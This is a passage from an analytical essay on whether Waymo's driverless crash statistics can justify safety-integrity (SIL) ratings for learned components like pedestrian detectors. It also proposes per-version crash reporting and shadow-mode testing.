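The injury results are clear enough that no plausible amount of bad luck would reverse them. The human rate for deaths comes from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. Waymo's record would support a lower rate than that with at most one fatal crash, but not with two or three. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a conclusion about deaths. The count of three may also be too low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it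 has the police report.

Showing that a self-driving vehicle meets the EU's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours would take 750 million miles of driving without a death, almost three times Waymo's total.

These rates also apply only to the conditions in the record. Waymo's comparison covers city streets but not freeways, in places with hardly any snow. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, where it snows every winter, and was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Both changes affect the learned components directly, because snow alters what the sensors detect and the sensors may sit at different heights and angles on a new vehicle.

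### From a vehicle's record to a component's level

Seven of Waymo's injury crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. Seven crashes is about one per 1.6 million hours, which looks like a SIL 2 rate, so a supplier might be tempted to claim SIL 2 for the pedestrian detector.

A fleet's pedestrian injury rate depends on more than the detector. The other sensors, the car's speed, its brakes and the pedestrian's reactions also affect it, and Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. Suppose a fleet hits one in 100,000 of the pedestrians who step in front of its cars. The detector might fail in one encounter out of 1,000, with the rest of the system preventing a collision in 99% of those cases, or it might fail in one out of 10,000, with the rest preventing a collision in 90%. The crash record would be the same, but putting the first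 detector into a car with weaker backups could cause many more deaths.

Crash counts also include crashes caused by other people's mistakes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 reportable driverless crashes. A crash rate can therefore overstate a component's failures as well as understate them.

Supporters of fleet data can fairly argue that nothing else tests a car on the real mix of roads, weather and people. Simulators leave out situations their makers did not foresee, which a fleet meets at the rate they actually occur. It would be strange to credit a detector for a well-documented training process but not for helping a fleet avoid four out of five injury crashes, since development checklists have never been shown to have a comparable effect on safety.

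That argument is convincing for the whole vehicle, and regulators who set a target accident rate should give fleet records heavy weight. It is much weaker for a component's integrity level, because proven-in-use rules were meant for an unchanged part reused in a new system, while a fleet record combines many versions of a network inside one system. Even for the whole vehicle, Waymo relies on a safety case and tests before release to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and uses its crash record only as a later check on those methods.

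### Making fleet records count

Operators could begin by publishing mileage and crashes for each software version. At Waymo's present rate, a version that drives 24 million miles would have about 16 injury crashes. A doubling to 32 would stand out, but a rise to 19 could easily be chance. If crash rates across many versions varied no more than would be expected by chance, combining the versions' data would be easier to defend.

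Before each update, developers could record how confident they are that it is no worse than the last release, then compare these forecasts with injury crashes and logged near misses. If they were right about as often as they predicted, an assessor would have a basis for crediting a new release with some of the earlier operating record, at least for failures common enough to count.

To earn credit for the detector itself, a company could run one unchanged version in the background of every car while newer versions do the driving. Analysts would compare the unchanged version's output with what the car's other sensors later revealed. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would collect the 30 million hours for the least strict end of SIL 3 in about three and a half years, but would need 36 years for the 300 million hours in IEC 61508. The detector would be long out of date by then, so this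 approach is more realistic for SIL 1, where the same fleet would reach the standard's 3 million hours in less than five months.
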